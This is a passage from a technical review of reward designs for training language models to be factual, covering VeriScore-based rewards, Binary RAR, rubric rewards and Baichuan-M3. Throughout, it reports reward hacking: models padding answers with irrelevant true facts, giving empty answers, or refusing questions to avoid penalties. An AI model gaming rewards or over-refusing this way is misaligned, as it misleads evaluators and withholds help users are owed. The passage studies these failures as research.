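| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked more closely and found that it had added correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. This model would have ranked above their main one if they had reported only precision and the number of supported claims.

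The answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes, which turned into a lecture on immigration law, shows why this pays. Suppose that answer makes 40 claims and VeriScore supports 38 of them. Its first term is 38/41, or 0.93. An answer that stays with Wildes might make eight claims, six of them supported, and score 6/9, or 0.67. The law is well documented and the man is not, so drifting to the law raises both precision and detail. (The claim counts are invented.)

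Even with the relevance bonus of 0.1, the focused answer would score only 0.77. The bonus can still work on most questions, because GRPO compares answers to the same question, and these often have similar precision. In an answer with 25 claims, a bonus of 0.1 equals the gain from only two or three additional supported claims. That may be why such a small bonus raised the average win rate by 11 points while lowering precision by less than two points. It could still fail on obscure subjects, where the model knows much more about the surrounding topic than about the subject itself.

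Amatya and colleagues found answers of this kind when they retrained the model with only the first term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China, and the first term was 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa, and the first term was 0.67. After they added the relevance term and trained again, answers with more irrelevant facts still tended to get higher rewards.

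Rewarding irrelevant facts doesn't necessarily make them more common, though. In the second run, 36% of the biographies contained such facts, the lowest share among the methods that produced full answers. On more varied requests, about a quarter of the model's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with a fifth for the untrained model. These shares are probably too high, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

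In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a different group also cited as Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward. The share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but so did the model's helpfulness score on AlpacaEval, from 54.7 to 42.2. They likewise noticed irrelevant facts and trivially true statements.

The ablation also helps explain why DPO fell so far behind in helpfulness. The DPO pairs reflect only precision, whereas the main GRPO model also has the relevance bonus. GRPO with the precision term alone is a fairer comparison, and its win rate of 43.5% is 5.7 points above DPO's. Adding the bonus raises the win rate another 10.9 points. Rewarding relevance therefore accounts for about two thirds of GRPO's advantage in win rate, and training online accounts for at most one third. One could also build the relevance judgment into DPO's pairs, much as FLAME discarded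 factuality pairs whose answers differed too much in helpfulness.

### Separate evaluators, but no human check

Chen and colleagues used different models to evaluate responses in training and testing. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified the claims, and the original Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance. For the tests, they used the two smaller models that Song and colleagues had trained for VeriScore, with GPT-4o as the judge of helpfulness. The gains therefore can't come only from exploiting the quirks of one verifier or judge.

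However, both versions of VeriScore reject claims that a search can't confirm, so a model that learned to prefer well-documented facts to obscure ones would score better under both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people validate the results.

Amatya and colleagues did part of the missing check. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims from six models, including one trained with Meta's reward, using search results as evidence. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so VeriScore probably underestimates precision. If the same rates applied to Meta's models before and after training, the true gain would be about 14 points instead of 23, because many of the original model's rejected claims would have been supported. That is still a large improvement, but the audit did not include Meta's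 trained model, whose errors might differ.

### Attempts to reproduce the gain

Independent training runs have not reproduced gains of this size. Amatya and colleagues started from the same Llama model and used Meta's supervised data, but they ran only 400 of about 3,700 training steps and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on factual instructions, while the number of supported claims fell on both. The average reward hardly rose during training. These results show that about a tenth of the training isn't enough, but not what the full amount would do.

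In *Only Say What You Know*, a version of the reward hardly changed Llama's average precision. On Factory, where Meta's model had improved most, precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, while recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%. The paper's baseline Llama model had already learned from examples how to reason, so its results may include some of what Meta's supervised stage contributed.

Amatya and colleagues also found that their retrained model answered more short questions wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short answers, the untrained model declined 81% of the questions and answered 15% wrongly, while the retrained model declined only 41% and answered 53% wrongly. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. The supervised stage alone had almost the same effect on both tests, so the reward neither caused these losses nor reversed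 them. Chen and colleagues tested their own model only on requests for long answers.

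## Binary RAR: one verdict for the whole answer

Meta's reward needs a relevance term because a model can make many supported claims without answering the question. In October 2025, two months after Meta's paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed a cruder reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, it removed more errors than a VeriScore reward and reduced helpfulness far less. This result is the strongest challenge so far to scoring answers claim by claim, but the comparison has flaws, and an independent test found much smaller gains.

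### Cached documents and a single reading

The training prompts come from real conversations in WildChat, which also stores the answers an OpenAI model gave. GPT-4.1 picked prompts whose stored answers contain checkable facts. Before training, Chen and colleagues searched Google with each stored answer and saved up to ten pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages.

During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword-based retriever selects eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the saved pages. Qwen3-32B then reads the passages, the prompt and the whole answer in one pass, without splitting the answer into claims. This made training two to four times as fast as with a VeriScore reward.

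Binary RAR is faster but checks answers against less evidence. Its verifier receives about 4,000 tokens of documents for the entire answer, whereas the VeriScore baseline retrieves about 1,000 tokens for each claim. The saved pages also match the stored answer, so they may not cover details that appear only in the new answer.

### Contradiction instead of support

The verifier's instructions allow an answer to pass even if it adds information missing from the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict it. Suppose the saved pages date Ilse Varga's doctorate to 1934 and don't mention her death. The sentence dating the doctorate to 1931 makes the whole answer fail, but "She died in Paris" doesn't, although VeriScore would reject both sentences.

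A support test would work badly with an all-or-nothing reward. If a search can confirm 95% of true claims, a flawless answer with 20 claims still gets a precision of about 95%, but it has only a 36% chance of passing on every claim. A contradiction test avoids most of these false alarms. It also works well when retrieval is bad. If the passages are irrelevant, all eight answers pass, so their advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the reward part of the update.

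The drawback is that checking only for contradictions is lenient. Of the claims that VeriScore's human annotators did not mark as supported, about 94% were inconclusive rather than contradicted, so even a perfect contradiction test would have accepted them. A model could therefore learn to fill its answers with details that no document mentions.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a lenient judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers to short questions, many of them wrong, and training with this judge taught the models to answer everything. In that experiment, "I don't know" earned half as much as an accepted answer. Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing, so a model never gains by guessing instead of declining.

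### Why one doubtful claim is expensive

If an answer has n independent claims and claim i passes with probability p_i, the expected reward is the product

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

Here is how that compares with expected precision, assuming that the verifier catches every error:

| Claims in the answer | Expected precision | Expected binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at 90% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
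| 10 at 90% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 at 90% and one at 50% | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 10 at 90% and one at 99% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 20 at 90% | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Adding one claim with a 50% chance of being correct halves the expected binary reward but lowers expected precision only from 0.90 to 0.86. The binary reward therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to drop doubtful claims. But adding a claim never raises the expected binary reward, and even the one with a 99% chance of being correct lowers it slightly.

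The binary reward also prevents a model from offsetting false claims with trivial true ones. An answer with one false claim out of five has a precision of 0.80, and adding 15 trivial true claims raises that to 0.95. Binary RAR gives both versions a reward of 0.

All-or-nothing scoring can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because when every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of being correct, about 97% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures. With 30 claims per answer, only 29% do, and if the chance also drops to 70%, almost none do. *SEVA* (2026), which trains models to verify facts, describes the same problem when nearly every sample scores 0. If just one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. On a hard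 question, that one answer is likely to be unusually short or vague, or a refusal.

A reward that favours refusal can teach a model to refuse almost every question. KnowRL, a method for short questions, makes refusing the better choice whenever the model is less than two-thirds likely to be right. When Amatya and colleagues retrained it, refusals reached 97% or more in every run that used a high learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage. Binary RAR's reward favours refusal whenever the model is less than certain to pass, so something other than the reward has to keep the model answering.

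### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty preserves the relative frequencies of passing answers, because the formula for the best policy gives each of them the same factor, exp(1/β). The conference version of the paper by Chen and colleagues presents a theoretical result that training makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

Plain precision from a perfect evaluator has the same property, since every error-free answer scores 1. Rewards lack this property if they include a bonus for detail or use a support test that gives obscure truths lower scores.

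Preserving this distribution can still make answers shorter. Suppose the original model writes five claims half the time and 20 claims the other half, each with a 90% chance of being true. The short answers are error-free 59% of the time and the long ones 12% of the time. So 83% of error-free answers are short, and the best policy writes short answers about that often, up from 50%. The shift would be larger on subjects where the model's claims are less likely to be true.

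### Results on two Qwen3 models

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evaluator doesn't find supported, except on PopQA, where it is the share of questions the model answers wrongly. The WildHallucinations prompts are about people, places and other entities, many of them rare. The last column is the average over ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

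| Training | Biography, hallucination rate | WildHallucinations, hallucination rate | PopQA, hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Ten-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most precise answers | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on precision | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
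| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The evaluator tests whether claims are supported, not whether they are contradicted, and it uses the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims as the VeriScore reward. The model trained with VeriScore therefore had an advantage on this test. Binary RAR still did better on biographies, which makes these results somewhat more credible.

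The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Cutting claims at random would have left about four correct ones. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 to five, so the model evidently didn't exploit the verifier's leniency by inventing undocumented details. Part of the gain could still come from saying little about obscure people, whose biographies already contained few correct claims. Chen and colleagues note that the trained model acknowledges uncertainty about some subjects.

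On PopQA, a short-answer benchmark, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and correct ones by only about two. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was as high as before training (20.6%, compared with 20.2%), so the model hadn't forgotten the facts.

Binary RAR's advantage over VeriScore is less clear on WildHallucinations, where the two rewards were practically equal. VeriScore's 12-point loss in helpfulness also appeared in only one of the two models. With the other, the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 41.7 to 38.4, while Binary RAR raised it to 43.0. But Binary RAR's lead on biographies was larger with Qwen3-4B, with 46.5% of claims hallucinated against 61.1% for VeriScore.

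### Weaker penalties and other forms of the reward

With β = 0.001, the model exploited Binary RAR by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In theory, the change should hardly matter, because exp(1/β) is so large at either value that the best policy would almost never fail the check. The stronger penalty probably helps by slowing the drift towards short answers over a limited number of training steps.

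The paper also lists 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B run, which kept its AlpacaEval score. The ablation may have used Qwen3-4B, whose main setting was 0.003, in which case the safe strength depends on the model.

Chen and colleagues also tried three rewards that lie between VeriScore and Binary RAR. All three lost more helpfulness than Binary RAR.

| Reward | What the verifier judges | Test | Score | Reported weakness |
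|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary VeriScore | single claims | support | 1 if the supported share reaches 0.5 | sensitive to style |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | single claims | contradiction | share of claims not contradicted | true but less relevant statements |
| Rating-based RAR | whole answer | contradiction | 0 to 10 | verifier favours certain styles |

They conclude that the method works because it judges the whole answer and gives a binary score. The third row changes only the scale, so it supports the claim about binary scoring. The claim about judging the whole answer is less certain, because Binary VeriScore can give full reward to an answer with half its claims wrong. They didn't test a reward that checks claims one by one and gives 0 if any of them is contradicted. If that reward did as well as Binary RAR, claim-level checking would not be the problem.

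### The VeriScore baseline and early stopping

The VeriScore baseline follows the work of Chen and colleagues at Meta, but its description includes only the share of correct claims, with no term for relevance or detail. In Meta's work, the relevance term accounted for 11 points of win rate, so leaving it out may explain much of the baseline's loss on AlpacaEval.

Early stopping further complicates the comparison. The rule was to end training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the general tests. The results include those same tests, so the rule itself helps ensure that a model "keeps the skills". Runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, but VeriScore runs ended at 1,000 to limit the damage.

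Even so, the published VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, more than twice the limit. A checkpoint within the limit would have scored at least 49.2 instead of 42.2, probably with more hallucination. But the shorter run also gave VeriScore less time to remove errors. Plotting hallucination against helpfulness throughout both runs would be fairer than comparing one checkpoint from each.

*Only Say What You Know* provides a partial retest, because its VeriScore reward included relevance and detail. Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies was 30.7% before training, 29.7% after training with that reward, and 29.6% after training with Binary RAR. In the original experiment, Binary RAR had cut hallucination on biographies by 30 points with the same base model. Binary RAR raised precision on Factory, the set of difficult long-form questions, from 62.0% to 67.6%, but recall fell from 82.7% to 73.1%.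 With Qwen3-4B, it lowered precision on biographies by three points.

This retest shows that another group can implement the reward without getting the large gain, but it doesn't refute the original result. The retest comes from a paper promoting a rival method, and the paper doesn't give the KL strength or the number of steps for these runs, both of which matter a great deal for Binary RAR.

### Later all-or-nothing rewards

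*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) tested a stricter version. A long answer earns a reward of 1 only if reference documents support every claim. A penalty of up to 0.2 discourages answers with little information, and there is no KL penalty. The table shows results for the variant that also checks a summary of the model's reasoning. The counts of correct claims are precision multiplied by the average number of claims per answer.

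| Model | Test | Precision before / after | Claims before / after | Correct claims before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Biographies | 28.7% / 75.7% | 16.6 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | LongFact | 89.9% / 97.3% | 22.6 / 14.7 | 20.3 / 14.3 |
| MiMo-7B | Biographies | 19.1% / 27.2% | 19.7 / 11.3 | 3.8 / 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B | LongFact | 84.7% / 91.2% | 23.3 / 15.9 | 19.7 / 14.5 |

Precision rose every time, which supports the idea that one verdict per answer can teach a model to make fewer errors. But on LongFact, where the models could already supply most of the facts, the number of correct claims fell by more than a quarter for both. The trained Qwen models also refused about 30% of the biography requests, according to people who read the responses. The missing KL penalty may explain some of the lost detail, though the support test could have contributed too.

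Wang and colleagues also compared their reward with one equal to the share of supported claims. The share-based reward gave slightly better claim-level accuracy, and the difference in whole-answer accuracy was even smaller. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not clearly improve accuracy in their setting. They did not compare the two rewards on general helpfulness, where Binary RAR's advantage was largest.

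Attempts to restore detail had mixed results. Adding a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's answers didn't increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods tested.

Refusals on short questions also depended on the prompt. In a separate test, half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model never refused. Binary RAR's PopQA result likewise comes from prompts that invite the model to decline, so it may not hold when users ask a question without that invitation.

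A KL penalty doesn't always prevent empty answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) used a faithfulness reward to train models to answer from supplied documents. Without the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B learned to write sentences such as "A film was made", which earned almost the maximum reward but hardly ever answered the question. With the penalty, Qwen3.5-9B still drifted towards refusals and emptier answers. A reward for having no unsupported sentences can also damage other kinds of writing, as *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found with creative prompts.

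## Rubric rewards: paying for what an answer should contain

Binary RAR gives an answer no extra credit for the information it includes, and the detail terms in other rewards count claims whether or not the question called for them. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting supported claims that were irrelevant to the request, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote full answers. In *From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues give each question a rubric, a checklist of the information a good answer should cover. They reward coverage of the checklist, both alone and combined with a check for unsupported sentences.

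### From two drafts to one checklist

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a rubric from the question and a reference document, if there is one. GPT-OSS-120B then merges the drafts, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. A point is required if either draft marks it as required, and optional otherwise.

If an answer covers r_c of r_t required points and o_c of o_t optional ones, its coverage is

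$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\cdot r_c/r_t & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\ 0.8+0.2\cdot o_c/o_t & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

or 0.8 if all the required points are covered and there are no optional ones. Suppose the rubric for Ilse Varga requires her profession, origin, doctorate, main work and death, and lists her teaching and her family as optional. A biography that covers everything except her death scores 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64, because optional points earn nothing until the required list is complete. Adding her death raises the score to 1.

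A rubric can also require information that nobody knows. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on questions where the right response, given the evidence, is a non-answer. In one case, an answer that asserted a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest one.

### Five rewards

The experiments compare five rewards. G is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. F is the number of supported sentences. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

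| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 R |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.5 G + 0.5 C |
| Mixed | 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 R |
| Rubric only | C |

The reward for grounding, detail and relevance adapts Meta's reward but replaces its precision term with the all-or-nothing G.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the 4,000 training questions came with a document, and the other half came from WildChat without one. With the grounding-only reward, the distilled Llama model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps early in training, so they added a fixed penalty for very short answers.

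### Results for both models

Grounding in the next table is the average of G over four tests: FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document), LongFact, and FActScore biographies with and without the Wikipedia text. Two other tests are out-of-domain: CL-bench, which uses checklists to grade how well a model learns from a supplied context, and a creative writing test, in which GPT-4.1 compares the model's text with a fixed baseline's.

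| Model | Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Qwen | Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | Grounding, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Qwen | Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
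| Qwen | Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Qwen | Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek | No training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek | Grounding only | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | Grounding, detail and relevance | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek | Grounding and rubric | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
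| DeepSeek | Mixed | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| DeepSeek | Rubric only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

(The paper's main table and its appendix label the first two trained DeepSeek models the opposite way round, and the labels here follow the appendix. For DeepSeek's mixed reward, the appendix figures average 0.451 for grounding and 0.436 for coverage.)

Rewarding only fully supported answers nearly doubled Qwen's grounding but cut its coverage by more than a quarter and its creative-writing win rate by almost half. The rubric-only reward had the opposite effects. Training on APEFT's biography pairs also made one model worse at spotting false premises, but rewarding only fully supported answers hurt performance even on tasks that have little to do with facts.

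The mixed reward was the only one that improved grounding and both out-of-domain scores for both models. On Qwen, though, the reward for grounding, detail and relevance fell short of improving all three by a win-rate difference of only 0.002. DeepSeek's creative-writing win rates were all below 6%, so small differences between them mean little.

The two out-of-domain tests also grade answers in ways that resemble parts of the rewards. The creative-writing test compares two answers, and the relevance term rewards winning such a comparison. Adding that term raised Qwen's win rate on this test from 0.180, which was below the untrained model's, to 0.292. CL-bench grades with checklists, much as the rubric reward does.

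In DeepSeek's results, the reward for both grounding and rubric coverage matched the grounding-only reward on grounding and doubled its coverage, so these results don't show a strict trade-off between the two.

### Biographies from memory

On FActScore biographies without the Wikipedia text, Qwen almost never wrote a fully supported answer after training, and G averaged between 0 and 0.006, depending on the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the model knows, which is plausible, since a checklist item for the date of death doesn't give the model the date. DeepSeek reached 0.29 with the reward for grounding, detail and relevance, by writing only three or four factual sentences per biography, so the near-zero result is less general than they describe.

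This test also distorts Qwen's averages. Coverage on it fell from 0.39 to about 0.04 under every reward, even the coverage-only reward, possibly because the untrained model was tested under different conditions. The drop on this test accounts for 70% of Qwen's loss of coverage under the grounding-only reward. On the other three tests, that reward lowered Qwen's coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43, and the reward for grounding, detail and relevance raised it to 0.55. DeepSeek's coverage on those three tests fell from 0.47 to 0.29 under the grounding-only reward, so its results are better evidence that grounding rewards make answers cover less.

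### When the checklist becomes the target

Training on rubrics alone can make answers worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a rubric reward and an accurate judge. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

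One likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The rubrics in *From Refuse to Richness* consist entirely of points to cover, yet Qwen's best creative-writing score came from the rubric-only reward. The two results are compatible because a story contains few facts to get wrong and has more room for additional material than medical advice does.

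*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem and added a measure of precision. Its reward, FORK, is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, where precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, FORK gives each rubric point one credit and splits it equally among the sentences that address that point. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter of a credit and may fall below the threshold for being necessary.

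On medical questions, a coverage-only reward made answers almost four times as long, and they beat the untrained model's answers in only 3.1% of comparisons. With FORK, answers were 45% longer than the untrained model's and won 68.0% of comparisons. Coverage rose from 22.6% before training to 32.5% with FORK and 35.7% with the coverage-only reward.

### Adding against multiplying

Wang and colleagues argue that grounding should be one term in a sum, not a gate that cancels all other credit. Suppose a biography of Varga covers all five required points and one of the two optional ones, so C is 0.90, but contains one unsupported sentence about a prize. The table compares it with three other biographies.

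| Biography | G | C | G × C | 0.5 G + 0.5 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Short, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Short, fully supported | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Full, fully supported | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Both formulas rank the short, clean biography above the full one with a mistake. If both biographies are flawed, the product scores both zero, while the sum still scores the more complete one higher. With the product, the model therefore learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer contains an unsupported sentence.

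The sum also has a weakness, because once one unsupported sentence has brought G to zero, further unsupported sentences don't lower the reward. A sentence that covers one of the five required points adds 0.08 to the reward, assuming the judge counts the point as covered even if the sentence is unsupported. If the rest of the answer is certain to be fully supported, the sentence must be at least 84% likely to be supported to avoid lowering the expected reward. If the rest has only a 20% chance of being fully supported, that threshold falls to 20%. This may be why the reward for grounding and rubric coverage improved Qwen's grounding so little.

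None of the five published rewards multiplies G by anything. Wang and colleagues report that a multiplied version transferred as badly as pure grounding rewards, but they give no figures. Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that the all-or-nothing score causes the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which tries to shorten answers without making them worse, notes that a high term in a sum can make up for a low one, and that multiplying by a binary score is the same as gating. In its experiments, multiplying by a graded score worked well, while hard gates produced overly short responses. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies penalties for flawed reasoning steps but keeps each factor above zero, so no single kind of fault can erase the reward.

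FORK's harmonic mean is also close to a product, since it is zero whenever precision or coverage is zero. But its precision is the fraction of sentences that pass, so if one sentence in ten fails and coverage is 0.90, the answer scores 0.90 instead of zero. Ryu and colleagues also tried a simple average of precision and coverage, which worked less well in their experiment. Precision rose from 53.2% to 55.3%, but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content with higher precision.

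### Why Binary RAR did less damage

Binary RAR also uses an all-or-nothing reward, but it left general skills largely intact. Its experiments included Qwen3-4B, the same model that lost half its creative-writing wins under the grounding-only reward. The two methods differ in at least four ways.

| | Binary RAR | Grounding only |
|---|---|---|
| An answer fails if | it contradicts the retrieved documents | any factual sentence lacks support |
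| KL penalty for Qwen3-4B | 0.003 | none listed |
| Stopping rule | stop after a drop of more than 10% on any general test | none described |
| Tests of other abilities | ten, mostly mathematics, coding, knowledge and exact instructions | CL-bench and creative writing |

The KL penalty is a strong candidate. Wang and colleagues removed it in their December 2025 experiments, so they probably trained without it here too. Chen and colleagues had found that Binary RAR produced very short answers when the penalty was too weak. Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate three times as high, which could have moved the model further from its starting point.

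The test for error could matter just as much. A support test also fails details that the documents don't mention, which makes each extra factual sentence riskier and strengthens the incentive to say less. It could also discourage invention more generally, although the judge is supposed to exempt sentences that need no source.

The stopping rule probably explains less, because it seems to have cut short only the VeriScore runs. The choice of tests could explain part of the disagreement, because mathematics and coding scores hardly changed under any of the rewards Chen and colleagues tried. But they also used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares open-ended answers, and Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score barely changed (12.6 before training, 12.5 after). They report no separate score for creative writing.

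A reward can also preserve skills by changing the model very little. When *Only Say What You Know* retrained Qwen3-4B with Binary RAR, the model's average F1@K fell from 60.6 to 59.7. Neither group ran the experiment that could separate the two main explanations, which would train Qwen3-4B with each test for error, with and without the KL penalty, and score all four models on creative writing.

### Baichuan-M3: factuality after competence

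The technical report *Baichuan-M3* (February 2026) describes a large medical model that combines rubrics with claim-level checks. The developers had trained its predecessor mainly on rubric rewards. Once that earlier model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details for small gains in reward, which raised the risk of hallucination.

They give two reasons against simply subtracting the share of false claims from the reward. The model can lower that share by adding true statements of little value, and a strict penalty can make it overly cautious, so that it shortens its answers, for example. Their reward uses weights to address the first problem and a gate to address the second.

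An 8-billion-parameter model extracts the claims, and a search agent labels each one supported, refuted or uncertain. The method merges claims with similar meanings, then weights each remaining claim by its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The factuality score R_fact is minus the weighted share of refuted and uncertain claims. If a refuted claim has weight 0.9 and two supported claims have weights 0.6 and 0.5, R_fact is −0.9/2.0 = −0.45, compared with −0.33 if all three counted equally. The weight is intended to represent importance, but similarity to a sentence only roughly measures it. A trivial claim that fills a whole sentence could get more weight than a wrong dose mentioned in passing.

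The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{fact}},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

where R_task is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and σ is the sigmoid function. The factor λ is below 0.01 when the task score is 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. The model therefore learns to give good answers before errors start to cost it anything. This gate works in the opposite direction to the one Wang and colleagues warn about. With G × C, an error cancels the credit for content, whereas here weak content cancels the penalty for errors.

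The steep gate can lower an answer's total reward when its content improves. If a fifth of the answer's weighted claims are wrong, raising the task score from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the total reward from 0.785 to 0.715. This can happen whenever the weighted error share exceeds 8%. Without the factuality training, about 8% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain, so many of its answers were probably near that threshold.

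The main comparison uses HealthBench, a test of medical conversations graded with rubrics.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without factuality training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Factuality training nearly halved both kinds of unsupported claim and lowered the task score by about one point. In a separate ablation that started from an earlier checkpoint, training with the task reward alone brought the HealthBench score to about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. Adding a fixed penalty on the share of false claims lowered hallucination but severely reduced the task score. The weighted and gated reward lowered hallucination about as far, to roughly 0.035, and kept the score near 0.665.

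That ablation changes the weights and the gate together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The developers also used "knowledge probes" to compare the model's claims with its internal knowledge. After training, a larger share of its remaining false claims (44.9%) agreed with that knowledge, which means they were misconceptions the model already held. The developers conclude that the training mainly stops the model from contradicting what it knows and doesn't teach it new facts. The factuality scores may share some of the biases of the checker used in training, because they come from a more careful version of it that uses GPT-5 to extract claims and runs fresh searches instead of relying on cached verdicts. The published tests of the factuality reward are all medical, so they don't show whether it would have harmed creative writing.
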